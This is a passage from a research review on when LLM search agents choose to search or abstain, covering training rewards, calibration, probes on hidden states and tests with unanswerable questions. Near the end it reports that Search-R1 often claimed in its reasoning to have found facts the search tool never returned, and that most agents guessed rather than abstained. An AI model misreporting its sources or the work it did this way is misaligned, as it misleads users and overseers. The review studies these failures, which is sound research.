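IKEA and KbPO both label questions before training, but training changes what the model can answer. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions their model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so at least one question in nine had an outdated label after those 200 steps. *Smart-Searcher*, a later version of *R1-Searcher++*, deliberately adds to the model's knowledge by training it to memorise retrieved facts.

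When Tang and colleagues used fixed labels from the untrained model, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, ran a similar comparison with their method, AKBE. AKBE also compares runs with and without search, but then trains the model to imitate one of its own correct runs. The model imitates a correct run without search if there is one, and otherwise the shortest correct run with search. AKBE adds this imitation term, with a weight of 0.05, to ordinary training on right answers.

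With Qwen3-4B, AKBE raised average accuracy over seven datasets from 46.7% to 48.5% and cut searches by 18%. When the examples came from a fixed, already trained model, accuracy was only 47.3%. Chen and colleagues argue that these examples relied on knowledge the model lacked early in training. But a different version of the model also wrote them, which may explain some of the gap. Producing fresh labels need not take much compute, since runs without search are short. AKBE's training steps were on average 15% faster than in ordinary training because its agent searched less.

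AKBE doesn't always make an agent more selective about when to search. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AKBE agent averaged 1.00 searches per single-fact question, compared with 1.05 for Search-R1. This suggests it still searched once on nearly every question, whether or not the model knew the answer.

Each method also uses a different threshold for counting a question as known. Suppose a model solves a question 30% of the time. AKBE counts the question as known if any of eight attempts succeeds, which happens 94% of the time. SAAS requires at least two successes in four attempts, which happens 35% of the time, and KbPO requires at least three in five, which happens 16% of the time. Under SAAS, a question's label can also change from one step to the next even if the model hasn't changed.

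Tang and colleagues tried all four possible thresholds. Requiring one, two, three or four right answers gave accuracies of 43.1%, 45.8%, 43.7% and 43.0%. The drop at stricter thresholds is odd, because they exempt more questions from the deductions and so should move accuracy towards the 46.5% of the agent trained on F1 alone. Some of the variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs. If so, the three points that SAAS gained from fresh labels are uncertain too.

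### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach has no threshold and rewards the model for stating its chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Let *z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts. To see why it makes honesty optimal, let *p* be the real chance that the answer is right. The average penalty is

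*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

so the average reward is

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its chance of being right, *p*. A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%. When *q* = *p*, the average reward is *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

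Not every penalty that encourages honesty has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest model earns

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance of being right but 0 for one that is certainly wrong, so the model would do better to give a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence than to make a reasonable attempt.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs in the prompt. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence, and it could not search for more. They also tested it on six other datasets.

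| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

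After the model was trained with rewards only for correct answers, its calibration error of 0.37 equalled its error rate and its AUROC was at chance, as would happen if it stated 100% confidence on nearly every question. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, RLCR's discrimination fell much less than the classifier's.

*CAS* (2026) argues that stated confidence works poorly in search agents because tool calls keep interrupting the text. *The Confidence Dichotomy* gives reason to doubt this, since its calibration rewards did improve trained search agents. It objects instead that RLCR gives right and wrong answers the same reward, 0, when the stated confidence is 0. It warns that this overlap, which its own reward avoids, may make learning depend too much on the training data.

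*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from confidence levels it already states. Suppose all five runs on a question give wrong answers with 95% confidence. Each receives a reward of about −0.90. Because the rewards are equal, GRPO gives every run an advantage of zero, and the model's overconfidence is not corrected. If one run had stated 60%, it would have received −0.36, and GRPO would have reinforced the lower confidence.

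Better calibration may also mean only that the agent has learned how often it fails overall. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with four calibration rewards, and calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of this improvement came from the agent lowering its average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, closer to its per-step success rate of 5.7%. Its ability to tell successes from failures improved less, with AUROC on early steps rising by 0.05 to 0.10.

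### From confidence to a search decision

A calibration reward does not by itself stop an agent from searching too much. Under RLCR, an agent that honestly reports its probability *p* of being correct earns *p*² on average, so any search that raises *p* still increases its reward. The reward even encourages the agent to check answers it is already fairly sure of. A search that raises *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the average reward, while one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03.

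Other methods therefore reward the search decision according to the model's confidence. β-GRPO, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues compared with AKBE, gives the full reward for a right answer only if the model was confident when it wrote its search queries, as measured by the lowest token probability in a query. A model can be sure what to look up because it knows what it lacks, so this measures confidence in the search rather than in the model's memory. With Qwen3-4B, β-GRPO was about a point more accurate than Search-R1 on questions needing several facts, but it searched only 5% less.

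*MetaRAG* (2026) ties a bonus to the model's own belief about whether it can answer. It probes this belief at each point in a training run, given the question and everything the agent has found so far. The agent earns the bonus if it searches when it believes it cannot answer and answers when it believes it can, but only if its final answer is right. Without that condition, a model that was always certain and never searched would earn the bonus every time. *MetaRAG* reports a better balance of accuracy and searching than other trained agents on seven benchmarks, and similar gains with other models and in longer research tasks.

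*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) likewise scores each decision by how reliably the model could answer the current sub-question with what it already has. It adds the average of these scores to the rewards for the answer and format. *AutoSearch* (2026) adjusts how many searches it rewards as the agent's ability to answer changes. Both apply to evidence gaps as well as knowledge gaps because they account for what the agent has already found.

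### Judging the question or judging itself

These results show that training can make a model search roughly when a question exceeds its measured knowledge. So an agent that searches because training rewarded it for searching may also be sensitive to its own uncertainty. The reward determines whether that sensitivity is useful to the agent.

However, an agent can also earn such rewards by learning which kinds of question usually need search. SEM, another method of this type, is an extreme case. According to *RL for Search Efficient LLMs*, SEM uses questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as examples of what the model knows and questions from MuSiQue as examples of what it doesn't. An agent could do well on this mixture by searching whenever a question has no answer options.

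That shortcut can't explain why IKEA's largest instruction-tuned agent searched more on hard questions than on easy ones within each dataset. But nearly every model finds questions about famous people easier than questions about obscure ones. An agent that searched whenever a question contained an unfamiliar kind of name could match its searches to its knowledge limits fairly well without using its memory of the fact in question.

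IKEA, SAAS and KbPO all used versions of the same dense retriever on Wikipedia. Testing them with a different retriever would not show whether they search based on what the model knows, because a rule based on the wording of questions would also keep working after the change.

A more direct test would be to take two models that know different facts, train them in the same way, and compare when they search on questions that only one can answer without searching. If each model searched mainly for the facts it lacked, the wording of the questions could not explain the difference, because both models would have read the same questions.

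## Do the model's internal signs of ignorance control its searches?

An agent that searches when it lacks knowledge may be responding to how hard the question looks rather than detecting its own ignorance. To distinguish the two, researchers examine the model's activations, from which they can often predict quite accurately whether it will need a tool. But part of that accuracy comes from how hard the question looks, and models' tool calls only loosely match these predictions. Other experiments show that altering features for familiar and unfamiliar names affects whether a model declines to answer, but they did not involve searching.

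### Telling uncertainty from habit

Comparing similar questions can show whether an agent is judging its own knowledge or just the type of question. If it can name the birthplaces of 50 out of 100 second-division goalkeepers without searching, it should search mainly for the other 50. If it is then trained on one of the missing birthplaces, it should stop looking that one up but keep looking up the rest. Whatever triggers its searches should also work on new kinds of question, such as drug doses, although a crude rule like "search for rare names" might work there too.

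Finally, a researcher can alter the internal signal. If the activations that indicate missing knowledge control searching, raising them should make the agent search more on the same question. This test can show that a particular signal causes searches, whereas the other tests can show only that searches vary with what the model knows.

### What a linear probe can show

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

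P(needs a tool) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The researcher finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* by fitting the probe to questions with known labels. For example, if the hidden state is just two numbers, (2, 1), the weights are (1, −1) and *b* = 0, then the total is 1 and the probability is 0.73. For the hidden state (1, 2), the total is −1 and the probability is 0.27. The weights define a direction, and the probe's estimate rises as the hidden state moves along it.

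A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses that information or that the information is about the model. The researcher gets the labels by marking the model's answers, and the model never sees them. A teacher who has marked 900 of a pupil's answers can often tell from new questions alone which ones the pupil will get wrong, while the pupil may have no idea.

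### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng and colleagues compared need, activations and action in two Qwen3 and two Llama models. They used their strict definition of need, which counts a model as needing the tool if it fails even one of ten attempts. Each model had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for TruthfulQA, 817 factual questions that invite popular misconceptions. A mismatch means that the model called a tool it didn't need or didn't call one it needed. The last column shows what the mismatch would have been if the model had never used the tool.

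| Model | Task | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch | Mismatch if it never called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arithmetic | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
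| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TruthfulQA | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% |

In all but one row, the model called the tool more often when it needed it, so its decisions were not random. But most of the differences are small, and in seven of the eight rows, never calling the tool would have matched the model's needs better.

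The strict definition inflates some of these mismatches because it counts questions that the model usually gets right as needing a tool. The share of TruthfulQA questions that needed a search also rose with the number of attempts, from an average of 22.5% with five to 31.4% with fifteen. The definition can account for some missing calls, but it can't explain why Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 45% of the problems it had solved in all ten attempts.

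Cheng and colleagues then trained one probe to predict need and another to predict the model's action, using 70% of the questions. They scored both on the rest by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The action probe scored at least 0.4 in most layers. On arithmetic, the need probe also reached 0.4 across many layers for most of the models, but on TruthfulQA it reached 0.4 in far fewer places. Llama 3.1 70B followed the same pattern, with its need probe reaching 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA.

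The weaker signal on factual questions matters because those are the questions an agent would search for. Cheng and colleagues point out that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem is visible in the problem itself. "867 × 671" is plainly harder than "21 + 59", but the wording of a factual question gives little indication of whether a particular model knows the answer.

### The gap between recognition and action

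If recognising a need led directly to a tool call, the two probes should point in similar directions. Cheng and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity,

cos(*w_c*, *w_a*) = (*w_c* · *w_a*) / (|*w_c*| |*w_a*|),

where *w_c* is the direction for need and *w_a* the direction for action. It is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions partly agreed in some middle layers, but they were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model chooses its next token. In the 70B model's final layer, the similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

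Perpendicular probes can give identical predictions, so Cheng and colleagues go too far in taking the angle between the probes as the reason recognition fails to produce action. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first will always agree with one that reads only the second, yet their cosine similarity is zero. The models' calls were also only weakly related to whether a call was needed, so the directions that predict calls and need would probably differ whatever the mechanism.

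Cheng and colleagues also compared each question's actual need with the need probe's prediction and the model's action. In most cases where the prediction and the action didn't match, the probe was right and the action was wrong, often when the probe was very confident. This comparison favours the probe, because they had trained it to predict need, while the model hadn't been trained to act on their definition of need. The comparison also appears to include the questions used to train the probe.

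A cleaner test used only the held-out questions. Cheng and colleagues forced a tool call whenever the probe predicted a need and blocked one whenever it didn't:

| Model | Task | Mismatch, model decides | Mismatch, probe decides | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% |
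| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% |

For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, most of this improvement doesn't require a probe, since never using the calculator would have reduced the mismatch to about 14%. The Llama results are more convincing because never calling a tool would have left mismatches of about 41% and 28%, so the probe must have picked out many of the right questions.

Even so, these experiments override the model's decision without showing what drives it. Cheng and colleagues altered activations along the action direction, which corrected 94–100% of the wrong decisions they targeted on arithmetic and 66–99% on TruthfulQA. They did not alter the need direction because, they argued, no output faithfully represents what a model internally recognises. But they could have raised the need signal and counted tool calls. If the number of calls stayed the same, that would be direct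 evidence of the gap, and if it increased, that would show the signal has at least some control over calls.

Asking the models whether they needed a tool worked less well than using the probe. Cheng and colleagues had them answer "yes" or "no", and the answers had a Matthews correlation with actual need of at most 0.23. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question. Asking also changed whether the models then called a tool on 18–49% of questions.

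The post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* offers the intuition that the gap may arise because training on human preferences teaches models to favour any answer over none. This would explain missing searches better than unnecessary ones.

### Steering a model with a probe

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments, each with easy, medium and hard tasks. The environments test calculation, factual knowledge and the ability to follow a procedure, such as tracing code. Without tools, six models averaged 69% on the easy tasks, 54% on the medium and 16% on the hard.

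When given tools, the models called them too often, and instructions did little to make them more selective. Telling Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive reduced its calls by 77% but also lowered its accuracy by 18.5 points. Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. It wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to make a valid call.

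Sun and colleagues next had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools, and trained a probe to predict failure from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. If the probe predicts success, the model's response is started with "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, it is started with a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the response, and can still decide differently about using a tool. The table gives the probes' AUROC on 2,250 test tasks, overall and within each difficulty level, and the effect of steering the model with these openings.

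| Model | AUROC | Easy | Medium | Hard | Tool calls | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | −21% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | −38% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | −45% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 | −52% | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | −36% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.96 | −34% | +5.2 |

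On average, the models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. That average combines a large loss for one Llama model with a large gain for the other, Llama 3.3 70B, and the probe probably contributed little to the gain. When Sun and colleagues moved the probe's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, changing which tasks got which opening sentence, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy stayed between 88% and 89% and its calls fell by only 6%, so the choice of opening had little effect on it. The results for the three smaller Qwen models are better evidence that the probe assigned the openings well.

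The probe also did better than simply asking the model whether it could solve the task without tools. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4% when the probe decided whether to make a call and 87.1% when the model's own answer did. The model can therefore report much of what the probe detects. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of the right decisions did not reduce its calls, which went from 0.94 per task to between 0.94 and 1.00, though a better training method might.

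### Do the models "already know"?

The paper's title claims more than a probe can establish. The hard knowledge tasks in When2Tool use invented entities so that no model can have learned the answers, such as the "coolant class" of "Taskforce Nimbus-73" or the year of the "Accord of Velmorath". The easy tasks cover facts like the capital of France. A probe could separate the hard tasks from the easy ones by how strange the names are, just as it could separate hard calculations from easy ones by the number of digits.

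The probes also work within each difficulty level, with an AUROC of 0.83 or more, so they cannot just be telling easy tasks from hard ones. But they could still be telling environments apart, because each level mixes 15 environments and the answers in some are easier to guess than in others. For example, "Is 104729 prime?" is a hard task, but a model that guesses will often be right. Suppose half the hard tasks come from an environment where the model succeeds 50% of the time and half from one where it succeeds 5% of the time. A probe that recognised only the environment would have an AUROC of about 0.78. A stricter check would compute AUROC separately for each environment at each level.

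As another control, Sun and colleagues trained a probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one threshold, steering Qwen3-4B with this probe gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, while the original probe gave 84.8% with 0.456. Labels based on the model's own failures therefore seem to help, but the difference is small, and the original probe also had more training examples. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may still rely on surface cues.

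Sun and colleagues also tested the probes on new kinds of question. They trained probes on three of the five single-step environments in each category and found that these steered the models about as well, but the test included the three training environments as well as the two new ones. The probe for Qwen3-4B did worse on real questions, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80 on six question-answering datasets, compared with 0.95 on When2Tool. This was still better than chance, but no longer much better than the best uncertainty estimates computed from a model's answers.

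Steering also cut searches on those datasets, by up to 56%. The largest cut was on 2Wiki, where Qwen3-4B went from 670 searches on 250 questions to 297, and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. But 297 still averages more than one search per question, so the reduction could come from fewer repeated searches. Telling the model that tool use was mandatory cut the number to 312, with 36.0% accuracy, a difference within sampling error. On TriviaQA, one threshold made the model answer at least 69 of the 250 questions without searching, and accuracy fell from 69.6% to 60.4%.

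### Reading the question or reading the model

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes how a probe can predict a model's errors without relying on any self-knowledge in the model. The probe may learn that the model is weak on history and treat any history question as risky, or learn that two-option questions are easy to guess. It may also learn the dataset's flaws. If the answer key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that correctly answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and the probe learns to predict errors on that type of question.

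To measure the effect, they compare a probe's performance with what question features alone could achieve:

self-knowledge ≈ performance with all information − performance with question information only.

If a probe has an AUROC of 0.80 and question features alone reach 0.74, only the 0.06 difference counts as self-knowledge. This measure is cautious because some information is about both the question and the model's memory. An unfamiliar name marks a question as hard and also gives the model information about its own memory, but the subtraction counts it entirely as a question feature. Seo and colleagues conclude that existing methods rely heavily on question features and that such methods do worse on new kinds of question.

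*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether a model can predict its own errors better than other models can, and found little advantage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting which of Llama's answers were correct. Qwen may have done better because it knew more of the answers, so the paper repeated the test without showing either model the response. It still found little sign of special self-knowledge.

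In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that such comparisons hide real self-knowledge, because models of similar size tend to get the same questions right and wrong. They tested three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Anything in Gemma's hidden states that predicts Gemma's success will therefore usually predict Llama's success too.

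Researchers trained probes to predict whether each model's answers were correct, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On the full test sets, probes on a model's own states had no clear advantage. When the test was limited to questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, they did better by about 5% in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. On mathematics, they had no advantage.

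This comes close to the test of two models that know different facts, but it concerns predictions rather than searches. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the outside model, because its signs of what it knows lead to the wrong prediction on every question in the subset. But those signs could mislead the probe only if hidden states contain information specific to each model, so the result still supports some self-knowledge. It also affects how to interpret the tool studies. On arithmetic, where Cheng and colleagues found the clearest signal, the studies' probes may mainly detect how hard the sum is. On factual questions, the signal is weaker, but part of it does seem to concern the model's own memory.

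There is also evidence that models can use such private information in their reports. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did. Their predictions also changed when their behaviour was changed, which would not happen if they were only following a rule about the wording of questions. However, the models were not predicting which facts they lacked, and Ashuach and colleagues note that the advantage in self-prediction often disappears outside simple settings.

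### Features for known and unknown names

The clearest causal evidence comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The study asked the models for facts about named basketball players, films, cities and songs. It labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, so the labels reflect what each model could recall.

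They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of features from a large dictionary. Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four entity types. An unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan", and to the film title "20 Angry Men" but not to "12 Angry Men". Unknown-entity features were also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended.

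To alter a feature, Ferrando and colleagues added its direction *d* to the hidden state,

*h*_new = *h* + α*d*.

The known-entity and unknown-entity features help control whether Gemma 2 2B answers a question. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and, in one example, a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced its refusals. Strengthening the known-entity feature could make the model invent facts about a player who does not exist.

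The changes were very large, though, with α around twice the normal length of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the two bigger models. The features also had only a slight effect when Ferrando and colleagues asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity, and it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown ones.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar entities and known answers suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him, because nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on that question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in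 one case chess.

The same mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised his name. Strongly suppressing them eventually made it decline to answer. A search trigger built on these features would probably miss such cases, since a famous name alone seems to activate them. The interventions again had to be very strong, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

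The familiar-entity features also do not indicate whether a stored fact is true. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering works on that wrong answer as it does on correct ones.

A model's internal signs of ignorance can also be active when it knows the answer. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to answer as a preschool student and replied "I don't know!" when asked for the square root of 27, which it normally gives correctly. Features for playing a child had strengthened the "I don't know" response. A feature for hard problems also contributed, and it was active even when the model played a graduate student and answered correctly. An "I don't know" signal can therefore reflect the model's role or the problem's difficulty,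 as well as what the model can recall.

### Agents trained to search

Cheng et al. and Sun et al. probed general-purpose models that could call tools. Neither group probed agents like Search-R1, which learned to search through reinforcement learning. That training could strengthen the link between lacking knowledge and searching, or it could teach the agent to search out of habit, whatever it knows.

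*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains an agent, SARL, to judge the state of its own search. As training went on, SARL wrote more distinct queries, while two other agents, AutoRefine and ReSeek, wrote fewer. The paper attributes SARL's increase to its ability to recognise when its evidence is insufficient. That may be right, but the evidence for this explanation is behavioural, and an agent that had only learned to keep varying its queries would behave in much the same way.

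Probes could help separate these explanations. Search-R1 searched on every question in the test by Lin and colleagues, so its decision to search cannot depend on what it knows. A researcher could still train a need probe on Search-R1 and on the Qwen model it started from. If both probes worked equally well on similar-looking questions, the information would have survived training without affecting the decision.

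Agents trained with rewards like those in IKEA or SAAS would allow a stronger test, because they answer some questions from memory. A researcher could raise or lower the need signal before the first query and count how often the agent searches. The test is harder to interpret after that query, because the hidden state also reflects the passages the agent has read, so a change in the signal may come from those passages instead of the model's memory.

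## What do agents do when the answer cannot be found?

Unanswerable questions are a strong test of whether an agent recognises that it does not know enough. An agent can do well on ordinary questions by searching until it finds something, without judging its evidence. When no search can succeed, it has to choose between answering from memory and abstaining.

In the cost-benefit rule, searching now adds nothing, because *p₁* equals *p₀*. If a right answer is worth *V*, a wrong one costs *L* and abstaining is worth 0, the agent should answer only when *p₀V* > (1 − *p₀*)*L*, or

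*p₀* > *L* / (*V* + *L*).

The threshold is 0.5 when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and 0.9 when the penalty is nine times the reward.

An agent may be unable to find an answer because the search collection lacks it, although the model may still remember it. Or the question may have no answer, such as who won a World Cup that hasn't taken place. Most agents guess far too often in both cases. Some stop guessing if the search tool reports that it found nothing, but then they are relying on the tool to detect that the answer is missing.

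### A search tool that can refuse

*Search Engines Never Say No* tested agents on 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent answered every question twice, once with the full index and once with a filter that removed the articles containing the answer (about 30 passages per question) and any other passage that mentioned the answer. With the filter on, a right answer could come only from the model's memory.

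An ordinary search tool still returns its best matches after such a deletion, however irrelevant they are. The refusing tool instead returned a short message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The agents had no warning that this could happen. They could search up to eight times, and all except Search-R1 had a prompt telling them to write "unknown" if they could not answer.

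The table shows what the agents did when the answer was missing, as percentages averaged over the two datasets. The remaining runs ended without an answer.

| Agent | Ordinary tool: abstained | Wrong | Right | Refusing tool: abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 82 | 4 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 62 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 50 | 12 | 57 | 26 | 11 |
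| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 41 | 32 | 3 | 40 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 51 | 41 | 4 | 47 | 45 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 1 | 94 | 5 |

For the first three agents, refusals raised average abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The agents lost few right answers because they remembered few of them. Haiku responded least of the three, abstaining on 80% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34% of those from Natural Questions.

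These agents' accuracy on answerable questions did not change, but the experiment's design guaranteed this, because the tool refused only when the answer was missing. Obeying the message doesn't show self-assessment either, because the agent can follow it without judging the passages or its own memory. The results with the ordinary tool are a better measure of self-assessment. With that tool, the same three agents gave wrong answers to nearly two-thirds of the questions.

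The wording of the message also mattered. These are the same three agents' average abstention rates:

| What the tool returned | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| Passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code with an explanation | 83.7% |
| The explanation, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

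Most of the effect comes from removing the passages. An empty list, which gives no advice, worked almost as well as the explanation, while a warning above the usual passages did very little. With the ordinary tool, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. These agents can tell that they have found nothing when the tool returns nothing, but they often fail to notice when the passages it returns don't answer the question.

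### Why Search-R1 keeps guessing

Search-R1 abstained in less than 1% of the unanswerable cases. When the search tool refused, the model searched more and then answered anyway. Its average rose from 2.9 to 4.6 searches on Natural Questions and from 3.5 to 5.2 on HotpotQA. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, the model claimed in its reasoning to have found something that the tool had never returned. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." That is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet*, so the model may have recalled the fact and described it as a search result.

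Search-R1's training explains why it doesn't abstain. It was rewarded only for right answers, so "unknown" scored no better than a wrong answer, while a guess with a 2% chance of being right scored 0.02 on average. Unlike the other agents' prompt, its prompt also didn't list "unknown" as an option. That explains only a little of its behaviour, because its abstention rose to just 4–5% when the refusal message suggested that answer.

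This result is compatible with SeekBench, where Shao and colleagues found that Search-R1 answered without good evidence less often than the other agents. In SeekBench, the alternative to answering early is to search again, not to abstain. Search-R1 responds to poor evidence by searching more in both tests, which works when a later search can find the answer. When none can, it eventually has to stop, and its training gave it no reason to abstain, so it guesses.

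### When memory is a reasonable fallback

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also mostly ignored the refusals, but this was less clearly a mistake. Across the two models and datasets, they answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory and about 43% wrongly, and abstained on 3%. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, they score about −4 per 100 questions, slightly worse than the 0 for always abstaining. Answering is better than abstaining if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.9 points. Their true score is probably a little higher, since the automatic marking was strict and rejected some right answers. But if a wrong answer loses nine points, as in the drug-dose example, answering is far worse than abstaining.

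Both policies score well below an agent with good self-knowledge, which would score 39 by answering only the 39 questions it remembered correctly and abstaining on the rest. These models abstained so rarely that any sense they had of which memories to trust barely helped them.

The agents responded more to an instruction in the system prompt than to the tool's message. The instruction was to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results contained no supporting evidence. With the ordinary tool, it raised the two models' abstention rate from 1.4% to 17.3%. Sonnet's wrong answers fell by about twice as much as its right ones. On Natural Questions, Opus lost mostly right answers, which fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%.

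Opus was following the instruction to answer from evidence in the results rather than from memory. The pattern may also arise because Opus can see when no passage mentions an answer it already knows, but can mistake a plausible name in an irrelevant passage for evidence when it doesn't know the answer. An instruction to answer only from evidence can then remove correct answers and leave wrong ones in place.

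### How well can real detectors trigger a refusal?

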